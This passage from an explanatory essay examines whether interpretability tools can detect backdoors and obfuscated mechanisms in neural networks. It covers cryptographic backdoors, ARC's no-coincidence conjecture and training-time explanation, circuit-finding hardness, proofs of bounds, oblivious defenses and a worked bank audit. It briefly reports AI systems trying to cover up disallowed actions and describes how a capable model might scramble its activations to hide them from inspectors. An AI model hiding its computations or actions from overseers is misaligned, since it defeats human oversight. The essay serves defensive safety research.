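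Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient test can distinguish. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. It would be remarkable if such a claim held for every possible circuit, and counterexamples are hard to recognise because "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition.

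A better test may also exist but be infeasible to find, which leaves an inspector with limited time no better off than if it didn't exist. Mathematicians knew Fermat's little theorem for over three centuries before they had the stronger primality tests of the 1970s, and nobody has an automatic way to derive those tests from the theorem. Obfuscation creates the same situation on purpose. If someone obfuscates a program that returns yes when condition *A* or condition *B* holds, we could use the original program to determine which condition was met, but we can't recover it from the obfuscated version.

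Still, a network that ran the Fermat test would not have a hidden algorithm in the sense used so far. An inspector could recognise repeated squaring in its weights and describe the whole computation in a sentence, but might not know why a particular number passes.

### If someone is trying to hide something

The argument from parity applies to gradient descent because it can't plan. Other hiders can:

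| Hider | How it could use a key | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Only if partial versions help, or if the structure is there from the start | Fails on large parities; most sampled neurons look readable |
| Trainer | Chooses the key first and builds the network around it | Proofs for special networks; cruder methods in practice |
| Capable model | Has to influence its training, or scramble and unscramble its own intermediate results | More reasoning that the model doesn't write down |

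Theorems about backdoors and obfuscation show that a trainer can hide structure in a network under standard assumptions. Tests on real models involve much simpler methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, including backdoors. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore hide knowledge from people who only ask the model questions, although in this case examining the neurons helped show how. These experiments did not cover trainers who use cryptography or inspectors who lack the original model.

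The evidence about capable models is more indirect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Both findings make a model's text a less reliable record of what it did, but neither indicates that a model has scrambled its activations. Lindsey responds by reading the activations directly, which would not help much if they were encrypted.

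How much a model could hide depends on which part of its training it can influence. If the model can affect only the labels in its training data, an inspector with the same examples could learn the secret rule too, as Kaneko proved. A model that wrote the training code could do more, because it could choose the supposedly random numbers in the first layer, as the dishonest trainer does in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction.

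## What can interpretability still guarantee in the worst case?

If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, no efficient method can work out the mechanism of every network from its weights alone, because a trainer could have obfuscated the network.

An interpretability method that works in the worst case would have to handle every network, including ones designed to defeat it. Using only the weights, it would have to find the network's mechanism instead of just limits on what the network does. An inspector who drops one of these requirements may still get a guarantee, but each option needs its own assumption.

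### Finding small circuits is also hard

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that accounts for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard circuits are to find in layered networks without attention. In one version of the problem, the inspector has a single input and a limit on the number of neurons, and must find a circuit within that limit that still gives the whole network's output on that input after every other neuron is turned off. This version is NP-complete, so an efficient method that always solved it would prove that P equals NP.

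The problem is probably harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that no input produces a mismatch. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help, and neither does accepting a circuit that is a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

Some easier versions of the problem are still useful. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, and switching them all off changes its output. We can put the neurons in any order and switch off the first half. If the output stays the same, we switch off more, and if it changes, we switch some back on. By halving the range each time, we need about 14 tests to find a point where switching off one more neuron changes the output. The neurons still on just before that point form a circuit that gives the original output. We know that this circuit needs the next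 neuron in the order, but it may also include thousands that it doesn't need.

Adolfi and colleagues think that current search methods are good at finding circuits of this kind. This could explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary neurons or stop matching the network on new inputs.

These results don't rely on cryptography, but they are about the worst case. The proofs turn hard puzzles into networks, and networks from ordinary training may be easier to analyze. The single-input version also translates efficiently into a satisfiability problem, and existing programs solve many large problems of that kind. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, though they think the evidence so far is against it. In the experiments they rely on, existing methods gave inconsistent circuits, which could also mean that the methods are poor. An inspector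 may not need the smallest circuit, just as a mathematician can understand a theorem without knowing its shortest proof.

### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

An explanation might be infeasible to find, or it might not exist. ARC has tried to make the question of existence precise, starting from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

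The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this idea to reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates that never lose information, so one can run the circuit backwards. The circuit's input and output each have 3*n* bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all possible strings, each of them would have a chance of 2^(−*n*) of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The probability that none of them does is therefore about

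(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2^*n*).

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect 1,024 of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have this property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind, and that one can write it down briefly. More exactly, it states that there is an efficient verifier, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

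- for every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

A counting argument makes this plausible. ARC suggests building a random circuit from *n*² layers of *n* gates each. For *n* = 20 that is 8,000 gates, which can be chosen and connected in fewer than 2^240,000 ways. If each circuit could have the property only by luck, with a probability of about 2^(−1,500,000), we would expect none of them to have it, so any circuit that does must have some structure that a random shuffle lacks. The argument doesn't show that a short piece of advice can describe that structure.

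The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. Only 2^*n* different cases then matter, so the chance that the circuit has the property rises to about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept such circuits when they have the property, so it will probably also accept some that don't.

The conjecture would be much stronger if it demanded real proofs, meaning that the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property. For any puzzle whose possible solutions are strings of *n* bits, we can build a circuit that splits its input into three equal parts, *x*, *y* and *z*. The circuit changes nothing if *x* solves the puzzle, and otherwise flips every bit of *z*. An input that ends in *n* zeros keeps them only if *x* is a solution, so the circuit has the property exactly when the puzzle has no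 solution. The stronger conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsolvable puzzle of this kind has a short proof that it is unsolvable. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is true.

ARC expects that its conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they aren't enough to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

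### The same question for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. They needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent. Whether a network has this property depends on its activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. In very wide, deep networks with suitably scaled random weights, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average is zero when its input is drawn from a bell curve.

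ReLU fails this test because its output is never negative and averages about 0.4. Even if two inputs produce unrelated values in one layer, this shared average gives their values a correlation of 0.32 in the next. A correlation of 0.5 grows to 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and it approaches 1 with depth. Subtracting 0.4 from every ReLU output removes the shared average. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

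For networks of this kind, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new coincidence, that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. They don't prove the corresponding conjecture, and their theorem covers untrained networks whose width usually has to grow exponentially with depth. In their view, if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, and if it is false, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits are common. But even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that good advice exists, not that anyone can find it.

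### Why obfuscation threatens the search more than the explanation

An obfuscated program can have an explanation that is very hard to find. Suppose a trainer starts with a readable network and runs an efficient, randomized obfuscator on it. The original network and a list of the obfuscator's random choices together explain the result, because anyone who has both can rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the same program, bit for bit. If the obfuscator always preserves behaviour, any explanation of what the original does also applies to the obfuscated version.

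This explanation is short and quick to check, so obfuscation doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture. But someone who receives only the obfuscated program has no efficient way to recover the original. An inspector therefore has to get the explanation from somewhere other than the finished weights.

### Recording structure as training adds it

ARC's main answer is to build the explanation during training. ARC argued in 2022 that if an explanation is no longer than the model, finding it by random search should take no more time than finding the model that way. Local search makes many small changes, so the argument has to hold at every step. Whenever a small change improves the model, a change of similar size must be enough to update the explanation.

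However, explanations aren't always shorter than what they explain. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining a regularity in it might require describing a moving pattern that spans 250 cells. ARC replied that such a pattern affects a random grid only if the grid is large enough for the pattern to appear by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too.

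If the search is infeasible anyway, ARC thinks it might also be infeasible to learn the difference between actions that keep people safe and actions that tamper with the cameras, even from perfectly labelled examples.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) stated the plan's goal more precisely. For every training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that has access to the same random choices and takes at most a constant factor longer. An estimator then uses the explanation to predict the network's average output over random inputs. On average, it must be at least as accurate as running the network on random samples for a similar amount of time.

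The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC can't yet define formally. Roughly, its estimate can't rely on the network behaving the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose a network returns 1 on 100 tested inputs of *n* bits, and the explanation supports only a default guess of 0 for the rest. Sampling would suggest an average output of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^*n*. It could estimate 1 only if the explanation gave a structural reason for the untested outputs to be 1 as well.

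An explanation of the network helps when a dangerous output is too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. If the explanation shows that they are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

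Explaining the network during training would also get around obfuscation. If training ends by obfuscating the network, the explaining procedure can keep the original network and the obfuscator's random choices. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from 2026, gives obfuscation as the reason for monitoring training. The plan is to detect each structure as training adds it and turn it into advice for the estimator, which estimates how often the model would cause a catastrophe. ARC would then train the model to lower that estimate.

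AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why the form of the advice matters. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a few pages describing them are a complete explanation of the network. But using that explanation means repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

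ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. Its algorithm tracks means, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next, and estimates the networks' average output more efficiently than sampling does. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the second layer. But the plan needs a general way to identify learned structure and turn it into advice, and ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this.

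If the method worked, finding the explanation might take about as much computation as training, which could be acceptable. The method would also require the trainer to keep honest records. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the advice, so a dishonest trainer could supply a false explanation.

### A dispute about what needs explaining

Later in 2025, a researcher who had left ARC that January argued that the plan has a fundamental gap. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. An explanation has to accept such facts as given. But if it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it would be useless for detecting deception. The researcher knew of no principled way to allow the first kind of fact while excluding the second.

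The critic also worried that a search that rewards better explanations could use all its compute deriving theories the model doesn't contain. For example, a model might contain the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without any theory connecting them. The search could then work on deriving the law of gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. Another difficulty is that companies often continue training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. If nobody recorded the earlier training, the explanation would have nowhere to start. The critic put the chance that the full plan succeeds at close to zero, while people at ARC usually said 10–20%.

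ARC responded in 2026 by making its goal more ambitious. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept only facts about the data as given. For a chess program, the method should predict how much losing the queen lowers the chance of winning, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. Unstructured details would add to the estimator's computing time instead of the explanation's length, so nobody would have to decide how much of a limited explanation to give each one.

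ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data that account for the model's performance. For example, "Obama follows Barack" takes few parameters to represent, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that selects for simple facts shouldn't accept it as a fact about the world.

This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but ARC hasn't tested it. It also shifts more of the difficulty to explaining learned computation, and ARC has no fully understood example of that. ARC acknowledges this and says it could no longer blame unexplainable facts if it failed on purely computational systems.

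### Asking the trainer for the key

An inspector could require the trainer to supply the change of coordinates that makes a network understandable before approving the network. It is easy to undo a known rotation or to rerun an obfuscator with known inputs. The inspector would also have to check that the change of coordinates doesn't itself perform the computation attributed to the network.

This assumes that the trainer has a key. If ordinary training produced the hidden structure, nobody has the key. A dishonest trainer could also explain most of the network correctly and hide the rest. For example, the trainer of a cosine network with a secret direction could truthfully describe how the network adds up its neurons but claim that the first layer is ordinary random noise.

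To prevent this, the customer can choose the random numbers. Vafa describes a scheme in which the trainer uses random numbers from an honest party and then supplies a SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a long computation was carried out correctly. The trainer can then no longer plant a direction in the first layer without departing from the scheme. Producing such proofs for large models still takes far too much computation. The proofs also don't rule out poisoned training data, since a trainer can follow every step correctly while using it.

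### Allowing only some architectures

A buyer could instead ban the designs that existing attacks need. The strongest white-box backdoors hide in a random first layer that training never changes. If the buyer required a first layer that was either fully trained or generated from a public seed, the theorems about those backdoors would not apply to the network. This wouldn't prove that the network is safe, because a trainer could still write an obfuscated circuit into the weights of any architecture flexible enough to hold one.

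A worst-case guarantee needs a class of models that someone has proved can be inspected efficiently. Such classes exist, including ordered decision diagrams, but nobody knows how to build something like a modern language model within them. The circuit-finding results also show that making networks shallower wouldn't be enough.

### Proving limits on behaviour

Proofs about behaviour can be useful even if the inspector's understanding is incomplete. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest way to prove a bound is to run the network on every possible list, which would take 16,777,216 runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. At the other extreme, a lower bound of 0% takes no work to prove.

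An inspector who understands the mechanism can find a middle ground between these extremes, with proofs that are shorter than trying every list but still give useful bounds. Misunderstanding the network weakens the bound but never makes it false. This is important when someone may have hidden the mechanism, because an inspector who can't understand an obfuscated network gets a poor bound, and so at least knows that the guarantee is missing.

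The bounds become much weaker as the proofs get shorter. Gross and colleagues attribute this to small, unstructured errors. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 points, but 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are independent, their total is usually within 2 of zero, and the network is almost always right. A proof that can't establish independence has to allow for all 100 terms reducing the lead at once, by a total of 10 points. Further layers can multiply this uncertainty.

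ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that proofs won't scale to large networks, and proposes estimating such errors instead of assuming the worst. It judges an explanation by adding two amounts of surprise, measured in bits: how many coincidences the explanation itself contains, and how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation.

Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always returns "true". Without an explanation, the 256 results are as surprising as 256 coin flips that all land heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. Stating that the last gate is an "or" takes 1 bit. An "or" gate returns "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the explanation and the remaining surprise now total about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit also computes exactly the opposite of the top half, so one of the two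 is always true. Describing that pattern takes 22 more bits and leaves no surprise, for a total of 23.

An inspector who missed the pattern would still have about 107 bits of surprise, which suggests there is more to find. But this warning works only for observed behaviour, so it would not reveal a backdoor that no test has triggered.

Bounds on average accuracy have a similar weakness. If someone proved that the network above is right on 99.9% of its 16,777,216 possible inputs, it could still be wrong on more than 16,000 of them, and an attacker needs to find only one.

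### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Sometimes a defender can repair a network's answers without inspecting the network. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, we pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and use it again to add the results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If we repeat this 501 times with new random numbers and take the most common answer, the chance of an error is below one in a million.

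A similar method works against an attacker who chooses which inputs to corrupt. In a version that Vafa explains, the true answers come from a polynomial of degree *d* over a finite number system, and the suspect model is wrong on at most 1/(3(*d* + 1)) of all inputs:

1. Take the input whose answer we want, and draw a random line through it.
2. Ask the model for its answers at *d* + 1 other points on the line. Each point by itself is a completely random input, so with probability at least 2/3 all the answers are right.
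3. Along the line, the true answers follow a polynomial of degree at most *d* in one variable. Fit that polynomial to the answers and read off its value at the original input.
4. Repeat with new lines and take the most common result.

Suppose the polynomial has degree 2 and the model's answers at positions 1, 2 and 3 on the line are 5, 10 and 17. The quadratic through these points equals 2 at position 0, so the repaired answer is 2. The defender never runs the model on the original input, so anything the attacker planted there has no effect.

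Repairing answers is harder with real numbers, because small errors grow when we extend a line. For rules close to linear in *n* variables, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a method that needs no fresh labelled data, and the number of queries to the model doesn't grow with *n*. But its basic version can magnify errors by a factor of about 20*n*, or 20,000 for 1,000 variables.

A defender can also clean a whole model if the true labels are close to a combination of a few parity functions with large weights, as they are for shallow decision trees. A standard algorithm finds those parities by querying the suspect model. The defender then re-estimates their weights from clean data, so the attacker's choices have almost no influence on the new model.

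These guarantees hold however the attacker built the model, provided the true answers have a known, simple structure. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few labelled examples. Vafa leaves open whether natural language has a comparable structure. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over slightly altered copies of an input, needs less structure, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input.

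Removal also doesn't reveal the mechanism. If honest training would produce the same dangerous behaviour, a cleaned model could have it too.

### An audit that finds nothing

Suppose a bank buys a loan-approval network with a random first layer. Before inspecting it, the bank's inspector thinks there is a 9% chance that someone planted a backdoor through the training data, and a 1% chance that the seller hid a secret direction in the first layer. In trials on other networks, the inspector's tools found 95% of backdoors planted through data and raised no false alarms. The tools can't detect a well-hidden secret direction.

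The tools find nothing. A backdoor planted through data would have escaped them 5% of the time, so its 9% shrinks to 0.45%. The other two possibilities keep their original 1% and 90%, since both predict that the tools find nothing. Dividing each figure by the new total, 91.45%, gives the third column of this table:

| Possibility | Before the audit | After inspecting the weights | After also checking the training record |
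|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted through data | 9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Secret direction in the first layer | 1% | 1.1% | about 0% |
| Neither | 90% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

The search lowered the total risk from 10% to 1.6%, so it was worth doing. But most of the remaining risk comes from the backdoor that the tools can't detect, so a longer search with the same tools wouldn't reduce it.

The inspector also runs the network on a million randomly chosen past applications and finds no suspicious approvals. If more than three in a million ordinary applications led to a suspicious approval, the chance of finding none would have been less than 5%. The inspector can therefore report that suspicious approvals are rare for ordinary applications and that the tools would probably have found a backdoor planted through data. The inspector still can't rule out that the network has a backdoor, or that someone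 could craft an application it would wrongly approve.

For the last column, suppose the bank chose the random seed after the seller had fixed the code and the data. The inspector reads the code, repeats the training and gets exactly the same weights, so the seller had no opportunity to plant a direction in the first layer. An honest random layer may contain equally good keys by chance, but as far as anyone knows, finding one is infeasible. This check takes as much compute as the original training, and it requires a setup in which rounding differences between chips don't change the result.

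A record of the code, data and seed that produced the weights doesn't rule out poisoned data, although it lets the inspector search the data directly. It also doesn't show how the network produces its outputs, so any claim about the mechanism still needs a separate explanation tested against the network.
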